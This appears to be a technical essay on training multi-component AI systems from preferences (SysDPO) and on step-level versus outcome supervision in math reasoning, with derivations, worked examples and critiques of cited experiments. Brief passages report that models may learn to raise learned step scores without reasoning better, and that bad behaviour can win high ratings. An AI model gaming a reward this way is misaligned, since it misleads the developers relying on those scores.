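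## A language model and an image model trained from votes on the images

When a chatbot draws a picture, the user sees the image but usually not the caption that the language model wrote for the image generator. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4, connected to the image generator DALL-E, for three images of a cat becoming progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote captions for a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat, and DALL-E followed each caption accurately. Yet the images did not show a clear progression, although neither component had made an obvious mistake.

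SysDPO, which Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trains both the language model and the image model from preferences between final outputs. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO) from single models to systems.

### Direct preference optimization

In the older way to train a model on votes, developers first fit a reward model to the votes, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, normally the same model before this training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a number β sets its strength.

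Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combine the two stages. They start from the known solution to the second stage. If x is the request, z an output and r(x, z) its value, the best model is

p*(z | x) = p_ref(z | x) · exp(r(x, z)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the value gives

r(x, z) = β log [p*(z | x) / p_ref(z | x)] + β log Z(x)

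The last term is the same for any two outputs on the same request, so it cancels when a judge compares them. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the model's own probabilities:

−log σ( β log [p(z_w | x) / p_ref(z_w | x)] − β log [p(z_l | x) / p_ref(z_l | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, z_w is the output that won the comparison and z_l is the one that lost. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined for each request has no effect on the best model.

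The reference model does have an effect. Suppose the image model can draw only two images, A and B, and judges prefer A 73.1% of the time, so A is worth 1 more than B.

| Reference model draws A | β | Trained model draws A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 88.1% |
| 20% | 1 | 40.5% |

In the last row, the trained model still draws the worse image more often, because the reference model strongly favoured it. Developers accept this because, according to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), staying close to the reference makes training more stable and discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward.

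### The system as a graph

SysDPO describes a system as a directed graph without loops. The request and every output are nodes, and arrows run from each output to the outputs that depend on it. The probability of everything the system produces is then a product, with one term for each output given its inputs. If one language model drafts an answer y and a second one reads the question and the draft before writing the final answer z, then

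p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | x, y)

In the system with images, the language model writes three captions and the image model draws one image from each:

p(y, z | x) = p₁(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) · p₂(z₁ | y₁) · p₂(z₂ | y₂) · p₂(z₃ | y₃)

Components exchange text, so the usual training calculation can't run backwards from the image through the caption to the language model. The factoring avoids this problem because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The DPO loss therefore has a separate term for each component, which developers can use to adjust that component.

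There are two variants. SysDPO-Direct needs a record of the intermediate outputs behind each final output, and it applies the DPO loss to the whole record (y, z). A record inherits the vote on its final output, so if an image wins, its caption counts as part of the winning record. SysDPO-Sampling works without records. It applies the loss to the probability of the final output alone, which is a sum over every possible intermediate output:

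p(z | x) = Σ_y p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | x, y)

There are far too many possible texts to sum over, so Wang and colleagues use a few likely ones. They find these texts with diverse beam search, which penalizes candidates that resemble those already chosen, and repeat the search after every training step. This variant doesn't work for their image model because it is a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and doesn't provide exact probabilities. In the recorded variant, they can replace the image model's term with a bound based on how well the model predicts the noise.

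The same choice arises within a single model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say the statistically correct objective sums over all possible reasoning, which is impossible to compute. The standard substitute uses one recorded piece of reasoning for each answer, although the preferences concern only the answers. This makes training erratic because reasoning is long and varies greatly. Mixing in a training signal from answers without reasoning improved results by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions.

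### The theorem and its support assumption

Wang and colleagues call a system β-perfectly aligned if, for any two final outputs, the odds that judges prefer the first equal the ratio of the system's probabilities for the two, raised to the power β. If judges prefer one image to another 73.1% of the time, such a system produces the preferred image 2.72 times as often as the other when β is 1, and 7.39 times as often when β is 0.5.

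By their Theorem 1, a system that minimizes the loss in the recorded variant is β-perfectly aligned if two conditions hold. The reference model must be uniform, meaning that every output is equally likely, and every combination of intermediate and final outputs must have a positive chance of appearing in the data (the support assumption).

An invented example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the records contain only caption A with image A and caption B with image B, and judges prefer image A 73.1% of the time. With β at 1, the loss requires only that the first combination be 2.72 times as likely as the second. A system that writes caption A 73.1% of the time and then chooses an image at random meets this requirement, but it isn't perfectly aligned because it produces image A only half the time. Records of caption A with image B would rule this system out. The same problem arises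 with agents that always use the same model in the same framework.

Real data cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Wang and colleagues generated four image sequences for each request, while the number of possible captions is enormous. What the components learn about the other combinations depends on how the two networks generalize.

### What the recorded variant asks of each component

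The theorem describes only the final outputs. Wang and colleagues don't work out what the optimum requires of each component, so the derivation and numbers that follow extend their paper.

If the system can represent any distribution, the minimum of the recorded loss is the usual DPO solution applied to whole records:

p*(y, z | x) ∝ p_ref(y, z | x) · exp(r(x, z)/β)

Adding up over z gives the first component's target, and dividing by that gives the second component's:

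p₁*(y | x) ∝ p₁,ref(y | x) · W(x, y)

p₂*(z | x, y) = p₂,ref(z | x, y) · exp(r(x, z)/β) / W(x, y)

where

W(x, y) = Σ_z p₂,ref(z | x, y) · exp(r(x, z)/β)

The language model should therefore weight each caption by W, the average of exp(r/β) over the images the reference image model would generate from it. W differs from the caption's continuation value, which is the average of r itself.

Suppose the language model can write an ambitious caption or a simple one, and initially writes each half the time. The image model turns the ambitious caption into an excellent image worth 3 one time in ten, and into a muddled image worth 1 otherwise. It always turns the simple caption into an image worth 1.5. With β at 0.5, the targets are as follows.

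| | Ambitious caption | Simple caption |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation value with the original image model | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| W | 47.0 | 20.1 |
| Target share if both components train | 70% | 30% |
| Target share if only the language model trains | 35% | 65% |

The last two rows use the same votes and the same loss, but the language model should mostly write ambitious captions when both components train and simple ones when the image model is frozen. If both train, the image model learns to draw the excellent image from 86% of ambitious captions, which makes them the better choice. If the image model is frozen, its terms cancel out of the loss, and the language model's target depends on how often each caption's images currently win. Images from the ambitious caption win only 42.2% of comparisons with images from the simple one.

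The jointly trained language model is therefore suited to the image model it was trained with. Paired with the original image model, it would produce images worth 1.29 on average, less than the 1.35 the system achieved before any training.

β log W is called a soft value. Here it is 1.93 for the ambitious caption and 1.5 for the simple one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for successive tokens (pieces of text) within one language model. In that setting, preferences between complete answers determine the reward for each token up to potential shaping. They also suggested using a version of DPO to train a language model and an image generator together.

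### A uniform reference turns the captions into noise

With the theorem's uniform reference, p_ref is the same for every record, so the optimum simplifies to

p*(y, z | x) ∝ exp(r(x, z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so every caption is equally likely, whatever the request or image. The language model should therefore produce uniformly random text, almost all of it gibberish, and the image model should ignore this text and choose the image from the request alone. In the example, if either caption could lead to any of the three images, the language model would choose each caption half the time, and the image model would draw the excellent image 94% of the time after either one.

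The paper's proof shows that the optimal probabilities cannot depend on the intermediate output. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the system learns to extract enough information from any intermediate output. A simpler reading is that the second component doesn't need the intermediate output at all. Such a system would satisfy the theorem even though its first component would be useless.

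Wang and colleagues argue that with unlimited preference data, alignment should not rely on a reference model. This is reasonable for the final outputs, because the votes determine their relative values. It doesn't carry over to the captions. Dividing the optimum by its sum over captions gives

p*(y | x, z) = p_ref(y | x, z)

For each image, the trained system uses the same mix of captions as the reference system. More votes make the values of the images more precise but don't change this mix. In the recorded variant, each component has a unique target only because the developers chose a particular reference model.

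Leaving out the reference model still amounts to choosing one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* describes methods that train on the difference between the model's own log-probabilities for the winner and the loser. On recorded captions and images, such a loss is the same as one with a uniform reference, so its ideal captions would also be noise.

### An image model that cannot see the request

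The noisy optimum is possible only if the second component receives the request. In the system with two language models, the second model receives the question as well as the draft. The image model receives only its caption, and random captions would contain no information about the request. If different requests call for different images, this system cannot reach the minimum that the theorem assumes.

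The resulting system may perform no better than chance. Suppose that half of users ask for a cat and half for a dog, and judges prefer the right animal 98.2% of the time, which makes it worth 4 more. The caption is either "cat" or "dog", the reference is uniform, and the records contain every combination of request, caption and image equally often. When the request is for a cat, a cat image usually wins after either caption. For these requests, the records with the caption "cat" favor an image model that follows its caption, and those with the caption "dog" equally favor one that does the opposite. The best fit is a system that picks both captions and images at random, so only half of its images show the right animal.

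A two-stage method does much better here. Developers would first learn the values of the images, which the votes identify, and then train both components to maximize them. With the same uniform reference and β at 1, the language model would write the right caption 98% of the time, the image model would follow the caption 98% of the time, and 96% of images would show the right animal. However, a system that swapped the two words would do just as well, writing "dog" when the user wanted a cat and drawing a cat whenever the caption was "dog". Developers couldn't tell the two systems apart from the votes, because judges never see the captions.

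*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for single models. If a model is too limited to represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model is accurate, two-stage training with unlimited data is never worse than DPO and is sometimes better. Collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't always close the gap. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO has the advantage.

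In practice, the reference language model already writes sensible captions, so captions that contradict the request are rare in the records and the conflict is much milder. The method therefore works with images partly because the data depart from the theorem's assumptions.

### Drafts that nobody recorded

The summed variant applies to the two language models. Its loss depends only on p(z | x), the probability of each final answer, so the votes can determine only these probabilities. Suppose there are two possible drafts and two possible final answers, and the optimum is to give the better answer with probability 0.7. Many pairs of components achieve this.

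| | Chance of draft 1 | Better answer after draft 1 | Better answer after draft 2 | Better answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| System B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| System C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| System D | any | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Three unknown probabilities have to satisfy a single equation:

0.7 = p₁ · a + (1 − p₁) · b

p₁ is the chance of draft 1, and a and b are the chances of the better answer after drafts 1 and 2, respectively. The votes don't determine which draft is more useful, because draft 1 leads to better answers in system A and draft 2 does in system C. Each hidden draft also leads to only one answer, so the method that used three votes to reveal hidden classes of judges can't be used here.

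The differences matter when someone reuses a component. Systems A and B perform identically, but combining B's first model with A's second gives the better answer 80% of the time, while combining A's first model with B's second gives it only 60% of the time.

The reference model also enters the loss only through its final answers, so it doesn't determine which of these systems training reaches. That depends on where the two models start, how the developers update them and which drafts the search finds. The recorded optimum is one of these systems. It has the same final-answer probabilities as the others, and the same mix of drafts behind each answer as the reference system.

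### Recording a caption and having it judged

Records of intermediate outputs provide different information from judgments of them. If developers record the captions, they know which caption led to which image. A log would distinguish system A from system B, since draft 1 appears half the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other.

Developers can also identify continuation values by combining records with votes on the images. For a given request, the language model picks among captions at random, so developers can average the values of the images that follow each caption. In the example with ambitious and simple captions, the averages would be 1.2 and 1.5. This works only for captions that occur often enough.

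Someone judging two captions can compare the captions themselves, for example on whether they are readable or contain private information. Votes on the images can't settle that comparison, however many are collected. The judge can also compare the captions' likely effects. For example, *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), which studies systems of several language-model agents, includes a prompt for an AI judge to choose which of two intermediate outputs is more likely to lead to a correct final answer, and a separate prompt for comparing the final answers. The first prompt includes an instruction to prefer outputs that are complete, accurate and detailed enough for later agents to build on.

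Such a judgment is a forecast of continuation value. The prompt contains the problem and the two outputs but doesn't describe the agents that come next, so the answer can't reflect their particular strengths and weaknesses. A judge asked about captions this way might well prefer the ambitious caption, even though the current image model usually muddles it.

| Data in addition to votes on images | What they can identify | What remains open |
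|---|---|---|
| None | Relative values of the images | How to divide the work between the components |
| Recorded captions | Continuation values with the current image model | Values with another image model, and whether anyone cares about the captions themselves |
| Captions judged for their own sake | Relative values of the captions as texts | How useful they are to the image model |
| Captions judged for their likely effect | The judge's forecast of continuation values | Whether the forecast is right |

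### The experiment with image sequences

Wang and colleagues tested the recorded variant on requests for three images in which an attribute such as brightness or coldness gradually increases. GPT-4 wrote the requests, covering 40 attributes. The language model Llama-3-8B wrote the captions, and the image model Stable Diffusion XL drew the images. Each request produced four sequences and therefore six pairs to compare. The paper reports 6,000 comparisons, but its figure of 250 requests per attribute would give 60,000.

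No people voted on the images. An existing program gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for the attribute, and the preference score of a sequence with scores a₁, a₂ and a₃ was

q = (a₃ − a₁) − |a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2|

The first part rewards an overall increase, and the second penalizes uneven steps. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give q = 1, while 0, 1 and 0.9 give 0.35. The sequence with the higher q always won, so the preferences contain no noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a certain win implies an infinite difference in value. The loss therefore keeps falling as the losing sequence becomes less likely, and the result depends on when training stops as well as on β.

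| Method | Average preference score | Images in the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Best of four sequences, no training | 0.16 | 67% |
| Train only the image model | −0.03 | 38% |
| Train only the language model | 0.23 | 65% |
| Train both | 0.25 | 73% |

Training both components worked best, but training the language model alone gave most of the gain. This makes sense because the image model generates each image from a separate caption, without access to the others. Picking the best of four sequences from the untrained models produced more correctly ordered sequences than training the language model did, but it requires generating four times as many images and scoring them.

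Two details make the gain harder to interpret. The program that created the preferences also scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks of the program. Also, the components were trained with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a different image model generated the images in the data. The paper's introduction attributes the 32% starting figure to the system with Stable Diffusion XL, so the before-and-after comparison may involve two image models.

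The captions can be odd. In a successful post-training example about ice thickening on a lake, the first caption ends with the instruction "Ignore the water conditions." A person judging the captions might have marked that caption down, but the image sequence did well.

### The experiment with two language models

The second experiment used the summed variant. One copy of a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, drafted an answer to a question, and a second copy read the question and the draft before writing the final answer. The training data were an existing set of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. These answers did not come from the two-model system, so there were no drafts to record.

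An automatic judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared the system's answers to 193 questions with the preferred answers in the dataset, and separately with answers from the same two models without training.

| Method | Win rate against preferred answers | Win rate against the untrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only, no training | 12.8% | – |
| Train each model separately with DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
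| Joint loss, train only the first model | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Joint loss, train only the second model | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Joint loss, train both | 19.8% | 66.4% |

The joint system won most often on both measures. With 193 questions, each counted as one win or loss, the standard error of a 19.8% win rate is about 2.9 percentage points. The 3.2-point lead over separate training is therefore weak evidence at best that joint training works better. The 66.4% win rate against the untrained system is much stronger evidence that joint training helped. Using four drafts per training step instead of two made almost no difference.

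Wang and colleagues suggest that the second model matters more because it writes the final answer and can see the question. That is plausible, but the difference between training only the first model and training only the second is also small compared with the sampling error.

### Why better joint performance does not identify component values

A higher win rate shows that the final answers improved. Systems A to D would all have the same win rate, so no test of final answers can show which one the training produced.

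The results for partly trained systems do not solve this, because whether the components appear to help each other depends on the measure. In the image experiment, training the language model alone raised the share of correct sequences by 33 points, training the image model alone raised it by 6, and training both raised it by 41. That is 2 points more than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests a small positive interaction. On the preference score, the separate gains were 0.43 and 0.17, but training both gained only 0.45, a negative interaction of 0.15.

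This arithmetic has a more basic problem. The language model trained beside a frozen image model differs from the one trained jointly. The four systems therefore contain three different language models and three different image models, and no subtraction between the systems isolates the value of any one model.

Image models can also come to depend on a particular style of caption. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the requests given to several image models. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the request describes, rewriting raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.63. But it lowered the score of FlowGRPO, an image model trained by reinforcement learning on the original requests, from 0.92 to 0.81. The effect of the same language model therefore depended on which image model it was paired with.

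*PromptRL* also solves the problem by training both components together, using scores for the images as a shared reward, and the resulting system reaches 0.97. During training, the image model generates some images from the original request and others from rewritten versions. Comparing their scores shows whether rewriting helps with the current image model. This comparison is more direct evidence about the language model than a score for the whole system. Wang and colleagues could have obtained similar evidence by pairing their jointly trained language model with the original image model, but they don't report that test.

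## Labels on the steps of a mathematical solution

Researchers can also learn about a component by labeling its intermediate outputs directly. They have done this most thoroughly in mathematics, where a program can usually check the final answer and a person can check each step. A step resembles an intermediate output because it depends on the problem and the earlier steps, and later steps build on it. However, a single language model usually writes the whole solution.

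A label on a step can record whether the step is correct, whether a person prefers it to another step, or how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. A step can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Three labels for one step

Suppose a language model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It could start by pairing numbers from the two ends, so that each pair adds up to 101, or by adding the first ten numbers, which gives 55. Most people prefer the pairing step because it leads to a short solution. But this model often miscounts the 50 pairs, so it does better when it adds the numbers in blocks of ten.

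| Label | Pairing the numbers | Adding the first ten | What the label identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct | Correct | Whether the step is valid |
| Preference | Chosen by 88.1% | Chosen by 11.9% | The difference in value to the judges, here 2 |
| Success when continued | 37.5% | 75% | The continuation value with this model |

The two steps are equally correct, but pairing is preferred and adding the first ten has the higher success rate. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the success rate equals the continuation value. A stronger model might succeed every time from either step, which would change the success rates but not whether the steps are correct.

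Incorrect steps can also lead to right answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a problem about a person who goes out three times a day and changes face masks twice each time. A model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", but still gave the right answer of 12 masks for two days.

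Labelling instructions often mix these qualities. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a positive label means that a step is correct and reasonable, while a valid but poor suggestion may get a neutral label. *VersaPRM* (2025) reserves its top label for steps that are also insightful and easy to verify. Adding the first ten numbers could therefore get the top label under one set of instructions and a lower one under another.

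### Early comparisons of outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback on its final result, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. Uesato and colleagues compared them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. One version learned to imitate complete human solutions. Another generated its own solutions and trained on those with the right final answer, so it needed almost no examples of human reasoning.

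They also trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, and a process reward model from labels on steps. The step labels covered 1,560 solutions.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
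| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Without a reward model, the two versions gave similar numbers of right answers, but the reasoning was worse in the version trained on final answers. The size of this difference is uncertain. The 19.8% figure is an average across raters. Counting an error only when both raters found one gives 7.9%, and counting it when either did gives 31.7%.

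The outcome reward model was unexpectedly good at judging steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can sometimes help achieve a highly rated result.

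Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems from the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They tested each reward model by using it to select one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The selected answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems with the process reward model, 72.4% with the outcome reward model, and 69.6% with a majority vote.

That comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the process labels concentrated on wrong solutions that the reward model in use at the time had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions, using labels from the large process reward model, and process supervision still worked better.

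People labelled each solution only up to its first mistake. The step labels therefore added nothing to a reliable verdict on the whole solution except the location of the first mistake, if there was one. They didn't measure how much each correct step contributed.

### Labels from continued solutions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates step labels automatically because human labels are expensive. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a language model continues the solution from each step N times, and a program checks the final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

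With more continuations, the soft label approaches the continuation value p. The chance that the hard label is 1 is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 8 continuations, the pairing step (p = 0.375) gets a hard label of 1 in 97.7% of cases, and adding the first ten numbers (p = 0.75) almost always does. The hard label therefore removes most of the difference between them. As the number of continuations N grows, the label shows only whether success is possible at all, which can be true even after a wrong step because a capable model can sometimes recover.

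This may explain a pattern that Wang, Li and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time with 4 continuations, but accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attribute to false positives. Labels were also better when a larger model continued the solutions, and noticeably worse when the model had not been trained on the test questions.

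The labels were still useful. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B with rewards after each step, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome reward model scored only the complete solution. A reward model trained on these automatic labels was also better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues note that their dataset was four times as large, and that the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differed from those of the models they tested.

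Developers can also estimate continuation values without generating new continuations. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. With squared-error training and enough data, the best prediction is the average outcome of solutions that begin the same way, which is again the continuation value. AutoPSV treats a large drop in this prediction as a sign that the latest step was wrong. But a valid step can also cause a drop. For example, pairing would do so if the model's success rate had been 60% before that step.

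### Correct steps and successful steps teach different things

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares labels from continued solutions, an AI judge and people. The team applied the first two methods to the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels were about 264,000 examples from OpenAI's dataset.

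One test of the resulting reward models measured how often a model's top choice among eight solutions had the right answer. In the other, ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step or recognize that every step is correct. The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Right answer when choosing among eight | ProcessBench F1 |
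|---|---|---|
| Continued solutions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Labels from continued solutions were slightly better than human labels for choosing right answers, although a simple majority vote did better than both, at 66.2%. But human labels were much better for finding errors, even though the human-labeled dataset was smaller.

The reward models differed most on solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these cases, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. A test based only on final answers doesn't reward finding such errors and may penalize it.

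The labels also require different ways of scoring a complete solution. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or 72.9%. But if half of the solutions continued from each step succeed, the chance of success after the third step is 50%, and multiplying the three scores would wrongly give 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying the step scores worked better for models trained on human or AI judgments, while using only the last score worked better for models trained on continued solutions.

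Their final reward models were trained only on solutions where the AI judge and the continuations placed the first error at the same step. In an earlier test, this filter kept about 40% of the data. The smaller final model reached 67.6% when choosing among eight solutions and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The filter can remove labelling mistakes, but it also removes solutions on which the two methods differ for a legitimate reason, such as those with a wrong step from which the model usually recovers.

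### Step labels in other systems

Recent work applies step labels to systems with several components. *PRO-Step* (September 2026) evaluates systems that search for documents while they reason. Its reward model checks whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. A valid deduction from a document the system never found would pass only the first check. *BioPRM* (October 2026) labels the steps of biological protocols and the type of any error, and evaluates each complete protocol separately.

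An agent's action may not be clearly correct or incorrect. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (August 2026) notes that researchers then have to estimate the action's quality from eventual outcomes, which turns a correctness label into an estimate of continuation value. The paper instead checks each operation's output against a specification written in advance. This needs no human labels, but a retriever could satisfy a rule about the format of its results and still return useless documents.

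A learned step score is also a poor target if a model can exploit the score's mistakes. *VeriGate* (May 2026) warns that models trained directly on such scores may learn to raise them without reasoning better. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, treats scores from reward models and AI judges as proxies unless developers calibrate them against the results of continuing or changing a step.

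The survey also shows why records alone may not be enough. Suppose an agent sometimes searches the web and sometimes searches a company's files, depending on something missing from the log, and it always succeeds. It might have failed half the time if it had always searched the files, or it might have done so if it had always searched the web. The log is the same in either case, so it can't show which action is better on average.

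### Learning a good policy from totals alone

Developers might not need step labels if they only want the system to perform well. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome supervision can be statistically almost as informative as process supervision for this purpose. In the paper's model, each step earns a reward, and the learner sees either every reward (process supervision) or only their total (outcome supervision). With only the totals, the learner can look for step rewards whose sums best match them, then use those rewards to evaluate new policies.

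With n recorded sequences of H steps, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures coverage. It is how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action, divided by how often the recorded policy did so, for the state and action where this ratio is largest.

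This kind of coverage can be much easier to achieve than coverage of complete sequences. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The recorded policy chooses at random, and the new one always chooses the first option. The new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded policy, so C is 2, but it produces its complete sequence 1,024 times as often. Earlier analyses used the second ratio, which made outcome supervision look far harder.

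"Almost as informative" can still mean a large practical difference, because the bound allows the number of sequences needed for a fixed error to grow with H³. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete sequences, but with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible values.

The advantage also disappears when a state includes all the text so far, as it usually does for a language model. Two different beginnings then never lead to the same state, so covering every state and action means covering every complete solution. The theorem fits a system better if different early steps can lead to the same later state, for example if two searches return the same document.

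### Why the theorem does not identify step rewards

The bound applies to the value of a policy, not to the reward for a single step. Suppose the true rewards for two steps are 0.2 and 0.6, but the learner estimates 0.6 and 0.2. The total is still 0.8. If similar errors cancel in every sequence, the learner can evaluate every policy perfectly while getting every step wrong. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that matching totals can't rule out such errors. Collecting more sequences doesn't help, for the same reason that comparisons of complete drafts and edits couldn't rule out potential shaping. Comparisons of fragments can rule out these errors if judges score only the rewards in each fragment.

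The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the observed total, but correctness labels need not add up this way. The solution about face masks gets full credit for its final answer even though one step is wrong. If developers value correct reasoning for its own sake, checking final answers misses part of what they value, and better coverage can't recover it. The theorem is therefore consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that models with similar final accuracy can have different rates of reasoning errors.

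Jia and colleagues also study step rewards based on continuation values. In an invented example, a model can start a problem with an ambitious approach or a routine one, and its current version chooses each half the time. It finishes the ambitious approach correctly 10% of the time, although a correct finish is always available. The routine approach succeeds 60% of the time, whatever the model does next. The success rate before the first step is therefore 35%.

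| Plan | Success rate after first step | Success rate after second step | Sum of the success rates | Sum of the changes from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious approach, correct finish | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| Routine approach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

Using the success rates as step rewards favours the routine approach, even though the best ambitious plan always succeeds. Using the changes in those rates favours the ambitious plan by 0.4, the true difference. The expected change from taking an action is called its advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policies as the original rewards, while using continuation values can lead to a worse one.

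Because this works for any policy, it also shows how little we can infer about step rewards from a good policy. The first step of the ambitious approach would have a much higher advantage under a stronger model that always finishes that approach correctly than it does under the current model. Both sets of advantages favour the same plan, but they divide the credit differently among the steps.

### Several noisy labels on a hidden stage

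Even when developers know which quality they want to measure, the labels will contain errors. Economists have a similar problem when they study how children develop skills. They can't observe a skill directly, only test scores and reports from parents and teachers.

*Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) models a child's skills at one stage as depending on the child's earlier skills, parental investment, the parents' own skills and chance. Later skills affect adult outcomes such as wages. A system in which a planner's work affects a writer's has a similar structure, but applying the results to AI is an extrapolation.

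In the simplest version, each measurement of a hidden quality θ has the form

Z_j = μ_j + α_j θ + ε_j

where μ_j is the measurement's average level, α_j is its sensitivity to θ, and ε_j is its error. A single grade can't show how much of the variation comes from θ and how much from error. Several grades can, if their errors are unrelated.

Suppose two graders score a model's plans, and a separate grader scores the finished solutions. The first grader's plan grades have a covariance of 2 with the solution grades, and the second grader's have a covariance of 1. If the first grader's sensitivity is set to 1, the second grader's must be 1/2. The covariance between the two graders' plan grades is 2, which equals the second grader's sensitivity times the variance of true plan quality, so that variance is 4.

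If the first grader's scores have a variance of 8, half of it is error. A simple regression of solution grades on these scores would estimate that each extra point of plan quality adds 2/8, or 0.25, to the solution grade. The correct figure, which excludes the error variance, is 2/4, or 0.5.

Cunha and colleagues prove that, when the sensitivities are known, two measurements of each hidden quality can identify its whole distribution. One measurement's error must be independent of the true qualities. The other measurement's error must average zero for all values of the true qualities and the first error, but its spread may vary. They use at least three measurements for a more general model that allows nonlinear measurements.

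The earlier result on classes of judges applies to labels that only mark whether a step is correct, with correct and incorrect steps as the two classes. If three labellers make independent errors and do better than chance, their labels are enough to identify each labeller's error rates and the share of correct steps.

Two AI judges built from the same model may make the same mistakes. In the plans example, a shared error could raise the covariance between the plan grades from 2 to 4. An analyst who assumed independent errors would then estimate the variance of true quality as 8, conclude that the first grader made no errors, and again find an effect of only 0.25. The labels must also measure the same quality. A correctness label and a success rate can differ without either being wrong, so their disagreement doesn't measure noise.

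### When the choice of scale matters

Setting the first grader's sensitivity to 1 looks harmless because a hidden quality has no natural unit. In an earlier version of the skills paper, Schennach, Heckman and Cunha (2007) point out that any order-preserving transformation of a test score is also a valid test score. They address this by anchoring scores in adult outcomes with meaningful units. Developers could similarly convert plan grades into the success rates of solutions based on those plans, but the resulting scale would depend on the model that completes the plans.

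*Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (Freyberger, 2021) makes Lewbel's idea of a free normalization precise by requiring that imposing the restriction not change the set of possible values for the quantity of interest.

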